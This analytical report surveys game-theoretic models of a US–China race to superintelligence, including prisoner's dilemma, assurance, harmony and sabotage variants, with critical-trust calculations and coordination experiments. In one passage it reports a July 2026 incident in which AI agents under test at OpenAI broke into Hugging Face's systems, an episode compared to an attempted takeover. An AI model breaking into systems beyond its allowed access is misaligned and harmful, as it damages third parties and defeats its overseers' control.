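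*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts from a similar premise about dominance to Katzke and Futerman's but reaches the opposite conclusion. Companies often gain by delaying an expensive and uncertain investment, since a rival may make the mistakes first. But waiting offers no protection if the rival's mistake would ruin everyone, and the winner takes everything. This is a good reason not to stop while a rival continues, but it is no reason to reject a joint halt, because then no rival would be left to make the mistake. Katzke and Futerman could accept the whole argument as an explanation of why the bad equilibrium is so hard to leave.

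Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, emphasises what it would mean to come second by asking readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI system in late 2022. The thought experiment illustrates how low S might be, but it doesn't compare racing alone with joint restraint. Pethokoukis also says, in *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, that America should already be discussing "the day after AGI" with China, which suggests negotiating over how to live with the technology once it exists.

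He challenges the trust dilemma more directly in *AI acceleration*, which claims that faster progress may be safer. If that were true of superintelligence, haste would reduce the danger, and Katzke and Futerman's inference from rapid progress to weaker control would fail. General technological progress can make a society richer and better able to pay for safety. But it is harder to see how a race between two governments would have that effect if each gained time by spending less on safety.

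Castro (2025) argues in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that the case for a ban is speculative, that today's systems are powerful tools rather than autonomous threats, and that a ban would weaken the American economy and national security. A government that agrees with him would see almost no control risk. If its rival thinks the same, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, or in deadlock if they see little value in a pause.

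His description of current systems is out of date in one respect. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, though the agents lacked the ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. An incident like this makes it harder to put the risk at zero, but a government can't tell from it whether the risk from a superintelligence is above or below 13 per cent.

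Two governments that feared the technology equally might still not both prefer a halt, because a halt fixes their relative positions. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose such a deal were worth only 0.3 to China, and the other payoffs in the illustrative model stayed the same. China would then prefer a joint race to the deal if it put the control risk below 8 per cent. Between 8 and 23 per cent, it would prefer the deal to a joint race but would gain by breaking it. Above 23 per cent, it would want to keep the deal as long as the United States did. Salib argues that the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a mutual deal. Restraint could become more attractive to China if the threat lowered its payoff from racing or if better terms raised its payoff from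 restraint.

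## Formal models in which the race can be either game

Whether better terms or threats would bring China to an agreement depends on how much its payoffs must change before restraint becomes its better option. Several researchers have built formal models that yield such thresholds. They share much the same fear, that a rushed system could ruin everyone, but their models allow different games. The oldest model contains no assurance game. A later one allows a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game but not harmony. A third allows all three games and adds a case in which only the weaker state races.

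### Choosing how much safety to give up

Roussel and colleagues trace the formal study of these races to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team that is 0.2 behind can therefore draw level by accepting a disaster risk 20 percentage points higher.

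Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anyone's capability (including its own), and µ is 1. A team that lowers its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one point, but also adds a point of disaster risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. If both teams think defeat is as bad as a disaster, they keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the added risk of a further cut cancels the benefit of a higher chance of winning. Each team then has a 25 per cent chance of a safe victory, although each would have had a 50 per cent chance if both had taken full precautions. This is much like a prisoner's dilemma, except that each team chooses a level of safety rather than one of two options. If µ were 2, cutting safety by one point would raise a team's chance of winning by only half a point, and both teams would take full precautions.

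Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the danger. With µ at 2 and the same two bitter rivals, their formulas give no risk when neither team knows any capability, even its own, 33 per cent when each knows only its own, and 42 per cent when both capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, only a team that knows it is weak takes large risks, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. When they are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. With µ at 1 and half the enmity, however, private information is more dangerous than public information, at 56 per cent against 42.

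States that fear uncontrollable superintelligence gain by learning that their rivals fear it too, but learning how close a rival is to building it may lead them to rush. An inspector who checks a country's safety tests could easily reveal both the country's fear and its progress.

In this model, a safe victory is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe victory 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams and runs from 0 to 1. A team therefore never loses more from a disaster than the whole value of a victory, and at full enmity a disaster is no worse than defeat. Roussel and colleagues drop this cap in their own model. The cap is less restrictive than it looks, because only the relative gaps between outcomes affect anyone's choice. On the scale used earlier in this report, where victory is worth 1 and defeat 0, an enmity of one third puts a disaster at −2. But *e* sets both the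 enmity between teams and how much worse they consider disaster than defeat. Bitter enemies who fear extinction far more than defeat get the same low *e* as near-friends, and anyone who sets *e* at 1 because the United States and China are bitter rivals also assumes that neither minds extinction more than losing.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race. The state with the higher score usually wins, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how often. Public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the case plotted in the paper. At that level, a state with a lead of 0.1 has a 65 per cent chance of winning. When luck matters more, cutting corners does less to raise a state's chance of winning, so two states that discover they are close together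 have less reason to cut them. States that discover they are far apart compete less whatever the level of decisiveness.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of their missiles without proving that they had them, the US Air Force privately concluded that the United States was far behind, and the United States hurried to build more. By 1961, when Washington learned that its estimates were wrong, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to show the model at work, so the fit is only weak evidence for it. They also consider a version of the model in which the loser's system can cause a disaster too. Both states then take less care, because each is responsible for only part of the overall risk.

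### A shared cost that one racer is enough to cause

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, replace the sliding scale with two options. A country can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or it can accelerate and give less attention to reducing risk. Accelerating corresponds to racing and the baseline pace to restraint, so even a restrained country keeps working on AGI. They assume that exactly one country will develop AGI, whatever the two countries choose.

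The country that comes first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If one country races and the other restrains, *x* is the restrained country's chance of coming first, which lies between 0 and 0.5. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. Both countries also pay a shared cost, *c*, if either of them races. This single number stands for everything that might go wrong, from misuse to loss of control, and so combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be. The payoffs are:

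- R = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*
- T = (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*
- P = 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*
- S = *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*

A country that races against a restrained rival raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second. In return it pays *c*. Racing alone is therefore better than joint restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

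When *c* is larger, Abraham and colleagues call the result a coordination game. With these payoffs, it is the assurance game. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 8, so the boundary lies at a shared cost of 1.6. The last column of the table shows how confident a country must be that its rival will restrain itself before restraint becomes the better choice.

| Shared cost (*c*) | R | T | P | S | Game | Confidence needed |
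|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | restraint never pays |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3 | 1.4 | Assurance | 53% |
| 16 | 6 | −8.4 | −10 | −11.6 | Assurance | 10% |
| 160 | 6 | −152.4 | −154 | −155.6 | Assurance | 1% |

P exceeds S by 1.6 in every row, so the joint race remains an equilibrium however large the cost *c* becomes. But a larger *c* makes that equilibrium easier to escape, because the confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back is 1.6 divided by *c*. When *c* is 160, that is 1%, so even a very suspicious government should hold back.

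The boundary can also fall without anyone becoming more frightened. If governments changed the prize so that the winner shared the benefits and the runner-up received 6 instead of 2, a shared cost above 0.8 would be enough for an assurance game. If caution took less time, so that *x* was 0.45, racing would hardly improve a country's chances, and the boundary would fall to 0.4.

By the same formulas, the race would be a harmony game only if the careful country were more likely to win, or if second place were better than first. It would be chicken only if *c* were negative, so that haste benefited everybody. Abraham and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic.

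### Repeated play and an event that ends the game

Governments can revise their AI policies as they go, and the prospect of future dealings can sometimes sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Fearon thought this prospect made agreements easier to enforce. But if the players know which round is last, none of them has a reason to cooperate in that round, so none has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

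Abraham and colleagues model a race to AGI as a series of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and the race ends when somebody wins, so nobody knows in advance which round will be the last. The delay probability, *d*, is the probability that AGI does not arrive in a given round. (They write it as *p*, which stands for control risk in this report.) The countries can agree on a grim trigger strategy, under which both show restraint until one of them races, and both race in every round after that.

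Suppose that AI earns nothing along the way. A country that breaks the agreement enjoys the lone racer's advantage of 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that same round, which happens with probability 1 − *d*. If AGI doesn't arrive, the other country begins to race as well and the advantage disappears. The cheat pays *c* in both cases. The agreement therefore holds when

*c* > (1 − *d*) × 1.6.

With an even chance of AGI in each round, the threshold is 0.8. Countries that face a shared cost of 1 would be in a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once, but in repeated rounds they can keep their agreement. If AGI is far off and *d* is 0.9, a cost of 0.16 is enough. If it is imminent and *d* is 0.1, the cost must exceed 1.44, and repetition hardly helps. The threat of retaliation deters cheating only to the extent that the victim will have time to retaliate. Countries in a tariff dispute can expect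 to have another year in which to respond, but a country that has just lost a race to AGI may have no useful way to do so.

This calculation favours the agreement in one respect, because Abraham and colleagues keep *d* the same whatever the countries do, although racing is supposed to bring AGI sooner. If racing cut *d* from 0.9 to 0.5, the shared cost would have to exceed 0.8 instead of 0.16 for the agreement to hold. Secret cheating would also raise this threshold. If *d* were 0.9 and a country took five rounds to notice the cheating, there would be a 41 per cent chance that the race was won or lost before it retaliated, and the threshold would be 0.66. An agreement that would hold when AGI is distant may thus fail as AGI approaches, even if neither country has changed its view of the danger.

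The full model includes income from AI before AGI arrives, which can help sustain joint restraint. Suppose each country chooses a pace at the outset and keeps to it, and the shared cost is 1. If *d* is 0.9, joint restraint is stable as long as it earns each country at least 0.07 more per round than racing alone would. If *d* is 0.5, the difference must be at least 0.6. A long wait gives steady income more weight. But a country that held back its most advanced systems might well earn less in the meantime, which would give it another reason to race.

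### Four worlds

Roussel and colleagues also let each state either race or pause, but they keep the older assumption that the danger depends on how careful the winner is. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and wins has none. A pausing state keeps developing its system with maximum precautions, so a joint pause ends with one of the two states owning a safe superintelligence, which is not what most people mean by a moratorium.

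A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* has no upper limit. Another quantity, σ, measures how much luck decides which state wins. It is meant to capture uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the formulas one state always wins. σ is the inverse of the decisiveness in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent when σ is 0.1, but only to 68 per cent when σ is 0.2.

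Each state has two thresholds. Let *s* be the chance that a racer's system is safe (0.85), *b* be (1 − *s*)/σ, and *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

*C* > *W* × (1 − exp(−*b*)) × *q* / (1 − *s*) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

*C* > *s* × *W* × (exp(*b*) − 1) × *q* / (1 − *s*) − 1.

For equally capable states, *q* is 0.5. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1, then *b* is 1.5 and the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Roussel and colleagues call the world below 1.6 Preemption, and a joint race is its only stable outcome. For equal states Preemption is a prisoner's dilemma, although their definition also covers other cases. The Trust world lies between the two thresholds and is an assurance game. Safe Harmony lies above 8.9.

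| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Assurance |
| 10 | 0.5 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Harmony |

If σ is 0.2, the Trust world lies between about 0.8 and 2.2. Both thresholds fall because states gain less by sacrificing safety, and the upper one falls further because a state that pauses now has a fair chance of beating one that races. If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a victory is good, states are in an assurance game when σ is 0.1 and in harmony when it is 0.2. A smaller prize also helps. With *W* at 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, the range is about 0.8 to 5.9.

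The fourth world, Subversion, requires a leader and a laggard. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so that it would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. When *C* is between about 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader still prefers to pause because it remains the favourite and would add its own risk by racing. Below 1.35 both states race. Above 3.56 both pause, because the leader does not need to trust the laggard in order to pause, and the laggard does better by pausing too.

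In this model, the race is an assurance game only if the contest is fairly even. At σ = 0.1, there is no Trust world once the leader's chance of winning on equal terms exceeds about 79 per cent. A treaty between unequal states would then have to restrain the laggard or give it something better than a 12 per cent chance. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by contrast, a laggard that isn't very capable holds off using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The laggard in the Subversion world is bolder because its haste can do damage only if it wins, since the careful leader's victory is safe.

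Besides differences in belief about *C*, Roussel and colleagues leave several complications to future work. They expect restraint to be harder when there are more competitors, and easier when it is uncertain who is ahead. They also point out that a US president faces an election every four years, so what is rational for the country over decades may not be rational for the people governing it.

### Sabotage as a third option

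In all these models, a state can influence the race only by speeding up or slowing down. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. His first game is a single-round prisoner's dilemma in which joint cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might bring, and finds that each makes the competition less stable.

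Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect sabotage to have the opposite effect. They compare it to nuclear deterrence and argue that a state will not bid for dominance if it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt. The two views differ on whether a country gains by sabotaging a rival that is holding back. If it does, as in Root's first game, joint restraint can't last. If it gains only by sabotaging a rival that is racing, the threat of sabotage favours restraint, as the threat of war does.

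Fear of losing control makes sabotage more attractive. In the illustrative model used earlier, suppose that one state is racing and the other can sabotage it, which reduces the saboteur's own payoff by 0.05. If the sabotage succeeds, both states return to joint restraint. If it fails, the racer carries on alone. With a control risk of 5 per cent, sabotage is better than joining the race only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to succeed. With a control risk of 30 per cent, a one-in-three chance is enough. The fear that leads a government to want a treaty may therefore also lead it to attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

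Root's last version adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate, including misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation on non-proliferation. If each year of racing carried a 2 per cent chance of losing control, a one-year race would be well below the 13 per cent at which the illustrative model changed from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, but an eight-year race would carry a total risk of 15 per cent. The same two states could therefore be in either game, depending on how long they expect the race to last.

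### Why the models disagree

The two-choice models are more alike than their results suggest. In both, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile when the expected loss from a disaster exceeds the extra chance of winning multiplied by the prize. In the RAND example, the extra chance is 0.2 and the prize is 8, which gives 1.6. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with equal states and σ at 0.1, the extra chance is 0.32 and the prize is 1, which gives 0.32. A racer there has an 82 per cent chance of winning and then a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe. At the boundary, the catastrophe means a loss of 2.6 (the lost victory, worth 1, plus a *C* of about 1.6), so the expected loss is 0.82 × 0.15 × 2.6, or about 0.32. Both models have a boundary of about 1.6, but this is a coincidence because the units differ.

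| Model | What a restrained state does | What determines the danger | Possible games between equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Takes more precautions | The winner's precautions | One stable outcome, safe or unsafe |
| Abraham and colleagues | Develops AGI at the baseline pace | Whether anyone races | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance |
| Roussel and colleagues | Develops superintelligence safely | Whether the winner raced | Prisoner's dilemma, assurance, harmony |

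The disagreement is about how a state should respond to a racer. In the RAND tables, a careful country that comes first still suffers the shared harm if its rival was racing, so its care protects nobody. If the harm instead occurred only when a racer came first, then with *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma up to a shared harm of about 2.3, an assurance game from there to about 5.3, and harmony above that. So harmony is possible only if a careful winner can keep everyone safe. To do that, the winner must again be able to shut down its rival's project, and even this doesn't help if the rushed system escapes before it is finished.

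Conversely, if pausing in the model by Roussel and colleagues meant a complete halt, a state that paused could never beat a racer. If a joint halt were still worth 0.5 to each state, equal states would then be in an assurance game at any catastrophe cost above about 2.3, and no catastrophe cost would produce a harmony game. *The Manhattan Trap* describes this structure, which fits a ban on superintelligence better than a race in which the careful competitor keeps going.

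A complete halt also makes deadlock possible again, meaning that both states may prefer a joint race to joint restraint. In both two-choice models, each state has the same chance of winning under a joint race as under joint restraint, but the race adds danger, so neither state can prefer it. A halt removes the chance of winning along with the danger. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an informal model posted on the forum LessWrong, two states that see very little risk may both prefer racing to pausing if they value winning more than they mind losing. Neither two-choice model produces chicken, which would require compounding risk.

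The assurance game may depend on how many options states have. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are public and states choose their level of safety from a continuous range, there is only one equilibrium, so there is no better one that states could reach by trusting each other. The payoffs in their model differ from those in Roussel and colleagues' model only in scale, so the Trust world results from restricting states to two choices.

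Suppose the states in that world are equal, σ is 0.1, the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe does a harm of 2. A joint pause is worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that broke it by racing at a 15 per cent risk would get only 0.45. But a state that cut its precautions slightly, accepting a 5 per cent risk, would get 0.53. With this option, the joint pause would be stable only if the harm were above 2.9, instead of 1.6. If states could choose any level of safety, the threshold would be 4. At a harm of 2, they would keep reducing their precautions to get ahead of each other until both accepted a 40 per cent risk, compared with 15 per cent in the original race.

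At costs above 4, the sliding scale helps because two states in a joint race would each gain by becoming a little more careful, and they could gradually return to full precautions without ever having to trust each other. A treaty could make the two-way choice more realistic by banning training runs above a fixed size. At costs between 1.6 and 4, though, its inspectors would have to catch small safety lapses as well as open racing, and small lapses are much harder to see.

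## Why states that share the fear may still race

In an assurance game, neither state wants to cheat if the other keeps its word, but Abraham and colleagues showed with a model that the two may still race. Each state must decide whether to hold back without being sure that its rival will do the same. A government can fully share its rival's fear and still decide that holding back is too risky.

### How much trust restraint requires

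Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability *t*. If A restrains, it expects *t*R + (1 − *t*)S. If it races, it expects *t*T + (1 − *t*)P. Restraint is the better choice when

*t*(R − T) > (1 − *t*)(P − S).

The left side is what A loses by racing against a rival that holds back, multiplied by the chance that B does hold back. The right side is what A loses by staying out of a race that B has joined, multiplied by the chance that B joins one. Solving for *t* gives A's critical trust, the lowest probability of B's restraint at which A should restrain too:

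critical trust = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the illustrative stakes used earlier, and the same control risk for both systems, it comes out as follows.

| Control risk | R − T | P − S | Critical trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.05 | 0.425 | 89% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 41% |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.25 | 19% |

All three rows are assurance games, but the trust a government needs before it should hold back differs greatly between them. At a control risk of 15 per cent, a government that is 85 per cent sure its rival will hold back should still race. Just above 13 per cent, where the prisoner's dilemma ends, critical trust is close to 100 per cent. Two governments that had become just frightened enough to leave the prisoner's dilemma would therefore probably still race.

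Critical trust also depends on how much a state dreads defeat. Suppose that a rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe, so that it is worth −2 instead of 0, and nothing else changes. At a control risk of 30 per cent, P falls from −0.25 to −0.95 and S from −0.6 to −2, and critical trust rises from 41 to 68 per cent. R and T stay where they were, because neither joint restraint nor racing alone can end in defeat, so the game is still an assurance game. (In the earlier case where defeat and catastrophe were both worth 0, racing alone would still pay at this risk.)

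A worse catastrophe lowers critical trust. With catastrophe valued at −20 and defeat back at 0, critical trust at the same control risk is only 6 per cent. Greater fear of the technology therefore reduces the trust a government needs in its rival, while greater fear of the rival's victory increases it. A campaign that raised both fears could leave the required trust about where it was.

### Risk dominance

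A government that has no idea what its rival will do might treat restraint and racing as equally likely. In a game between equals, the choice that does better at even odds leads to the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, a concept John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in 1988. Joint restraint is risk-dominant when critical trust is below 50 per cent, that is, when R − T is larger than P − S.

With the illustrative stakes, restraint becomes the safer bet once the control risk passes 26 per cent. Between 13 and 26 per cent, both states prefer joint restraint, but racing is the safer bet. If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, racing stays the safer bet up to a control risk of 42 per cent.

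Game theory gives a reason to take this boundary seriously. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that small private errors in what players know about the payoffs can push them to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose each government estimates the control risk with a slight error that the other can't see. A government whose estimate is just above 13 per cent knows that its rival's may well be just below, in which case the rival will certainly race, so it races too. A government with a slightly higher estimate can foresee this and also races. The same reasoning applies to successively higher estimates up to 26 per cent, where a government that sees even odds of its rival racing no longer does better by racing itself. Two governments that both put the risk at 20 per cent could therefore race, although neither would want to if it could be certain of the other's estimate.

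### How a frightened state can prove it

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, developed a theory of this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a trustworthy state has assurance-game preferences, meaning it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, while an untrustworthy state has prisoner's dilemma preferences. States cannot see which kind they are facing, so two trustworthy states can fall into conflict if either trusts the other too little. Kydd uses "trust" to mean a belief about what the rival wants, whereas critical trust concerns what the rival will do.

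Kydd's remedy is a *costly signal*, a gesture that a trustworthy state would be willing to make but an untrustworthy one would not. Suppose A is either the optimist or the pessimist of earlier sections, who put the control risk at 5 and 30 per cent. B will hold back if A dismantles part of its computing capacity, and will race otherwise. A pessimist gains 0.85 by persuading B, since it gets joint restraint, worth 0.6, instead of a joint race, worth −0.25. An optimist gains 0.475, since it would use B's restraint to race alone, worth 0.85, instead of in a joint race, worth 0.375. If the loss from dismantling is more than 0.475 and less than 0.85, only a pessimist will accept it, so B can safely believe the signal. If the loss is smaller, an optimist would accept it too.

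Kydd's main example of success is the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops, whether or not the West made cuts too. A government bent on conquest would have had little reason to do that.

The sacrifice is large, though, since 0.475 is nearly half the distance between defeat and a safe victory on the illustrative scale. It could be smaller if the gesture mainly hurt a state that meant to race, as it might if A gave up the chips it would need to win. But if B turned out to be an optimist, A would have crippled its own programme just before a race. Small gestures avoid that danger, but they prove little because they leave A able to race.

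*The Manhattan Trap* considers a more demanding kind of commitment, one that would make cooperation a state's best choice whatever its rival does. For example, a state could stake its reputation on a public promise. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh a threat to their survival. A costly signal is less demanding because it only has to show what a state already wants.

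### What people do in stag hunts

Economists have tested whether people reach the better equilibrium when the only obstacle is doubt about what others will do, and the early results were discouraging. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment in which each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. Their pay depended on their own number and on the lowest number anyone chose. Each person earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but someone who chose 7 when the lowest number was 1 earned only $0.10.

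Everyone choosing 7 is the best equilibrium for all the players. But over ten rounds the groups slid quickly to the worst equilibrium, according to *When and Why?* (Devetag and Ortmann, 2006), a review of this and later experiments. When the experimenters removed the penalty for choosing above the lowest number, people soon moved to the best outcome. When the penalty returned, the groups slid again.

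Group size explains much of this. Suppose a player expects the lowest number among the others to be either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is the better bet if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. A player with one partner therefore needs to be just over 50 per cent sure of that partner, while a player with 13 others, who choose independently, must be about 95 per cent sure of each. Pairs who played together repeatedly did reach the best outcome, but pairs with changing partners did not.

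A treaty on superintelligence might depend on more than two states. If a state had to rely on four others to hold back, and any one of them could spoil the agreement by racing, a critical trust of 41 per cent would require about 80 per cent trust in each.

The other early experiments used two players. In *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (1987, published 1990), Ross, Cooper and colleagues added to a stag hunt an extra, cooperative option that no self-interested player should choose. Players did not always reach the better equilibrium. Changing the extra option's payoffs affected which equilibrium they reached, perhaps because some players at first expected an unusually cooperative partner.

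Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, then let players send messages. In one game, a plain stag hunt, two players who both took the risky option got 1,000 points each, a player who took it alone got nothing, and the safe option always gave 800. Critical trust is therefore 80 per cent. Without communication, players regularly failed to reach the better outcome. Messages from one player to the other only partly solved this, but when both players sent messages, the failures disappeared. In the games that added a cooperative option, two-way messages did not always help.

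That result may make diplomacy look more effective than it is. A player who takes the safe option in the plain stag hunt gets 800 whatever the partner does, so it has no reason to mislead the partner. A state that means to race has a reason to mislead its rival, because it is better off if the rival stops. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that promises should carry no weight in such cases, since a player would make them whatever it intended to do.

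The evidence on Aumann's argument is mixed. Devetag and Ortmann cite a comparison by Clark, Kay and Sefton that supports it. But in *A Test of Aumann's Conjecture*, Charness (2000) found that players mostly reached the better equilibrium when one of them sent a written signal before acting. Without signals, they generally ended up in the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Some later experiments are more encouraging than the early ones. In one by Rankin, van Huyck and Battalio, which Devetag and Ortmann describe, groups of eight people played 75 stag hunts with changing partners. The payoff to the safe option was a random fraction of the best payoff, and that fraction is the game's critical trust. When it was above one half, making the safe option risk-dominant, players still took the risky option 65 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent in the last ten.

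A lasting partner also helps. In an experiment by Clark and Sefton, 60 per cent of people took the risky option in the first round if they knew they would keep the same partner, compared with 30 per cent if partners would change. Weber got large groups to cooperate by starting with small ones and adding members who knew the group's record. Devetag and Ortmann conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it.

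Like the pairs who did well in these experiments, the United States and China are lasting partners who can talk to each other. But the players learned to trust by playing many rounds and losing small sums when they were wrong, and a state that holds back while its rival wins may not get another round. Devetag and Ortmann also concede that researchers have paid little attention to how closely these games match real situations.

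### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Unlike the players in a stag hunt, who know exactly what will go wrong and when, governments don't know which AI system would be the first to escape control. Experiments on climate change suggest that not knowing the point at which disaster would strike can matter more than not knowing how bad it would be.

Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argued that if countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies, the prospect of catastrophe itself enforces an agreement to stay short of it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150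 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, neither of which was binding.

The game is an assurance game. An equal share of the 150 chips is 15, which costs €6. If the other nine players have bought theirs, the tenth avoids a €15 loss by paying €6, so nobody has a reason to drop out. Buying nothing is also an equilibrium, because one player can't reach 150 alone.

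Now suppose the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. Each chip above 100 then reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the ordinary benefit brings the chip's value to €0.20, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. Each player wants the others to buy it but loses by buying it, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

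| What the players did not know | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Average number of chips | Players who bought fewer than they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 2% |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 | 2% |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 82% |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 | 75% |

Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought so few chips that disaster was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. The two groups that failed despite knowing the threshold each did so because one member bought far fewer chips than promised.

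Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the level of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95, after subtracting the ordinary benefit that chip would have brought. If the threshold lies within a range of 10 chips, leaving one out raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which costs the player €1.50 on average. If the range is 20 chips, it costs only €0.75. The saving and the expected loss are equal at a range of about 15.8 chips, and above that a player gains by leaving the chip out.

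The students behaved much as this predicts. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten were certain to avoid disaster and the other six had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding it. With a range of 140 to 160, every group failed. The paper's total is 500 students, but its results for the known threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results so closely that perhaps only the three ranges in between are new evidence.

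Nobody has run this experiment with AI, so applying it to superintelligence is an inference. Suppose the two states are holding back, which is worth 0.6 to each, and that moving one step ahead would be worth an extra 0.1. Suppose also that one of the coming steps will produce a system that escapes control, which is worth −2 to each. If that step is equally likely to be any of the next ten, taking one more step alone has an expected value of 0.43, so each state keeps holding back. If it is equally likely to be any of the next 50, the chance that the next step is the dangerous one is only 2 per cent. Taking it alone then has an expected value of about 0.65, so each state does.

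When the rival catches up, the extra 0.1 disappears and both face the same choice again, one step closer to the danger. If they looked only one step ahead, they would stop after 23 steps, having run a 46 per cent risk of disaster for an advantage that neither kept. Governments that expected their rivals to match every step might stop earlier. But each step would look reasonably safe when they took it, and each step that passed without disaster might persuade them the danger was further off than they had thought.

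The comparison with the climate game is imperfect in both directions. In a game with ten players, a player who withholds a chip bears only a tenth of the resulting harm. Two states that both fear ruin would each bear half, so they have less reason to leave caution to others. But generous players in the climate game can make up for selfish ones, while one state's restraint can't undo the harm if another builds an uncontrollable system.

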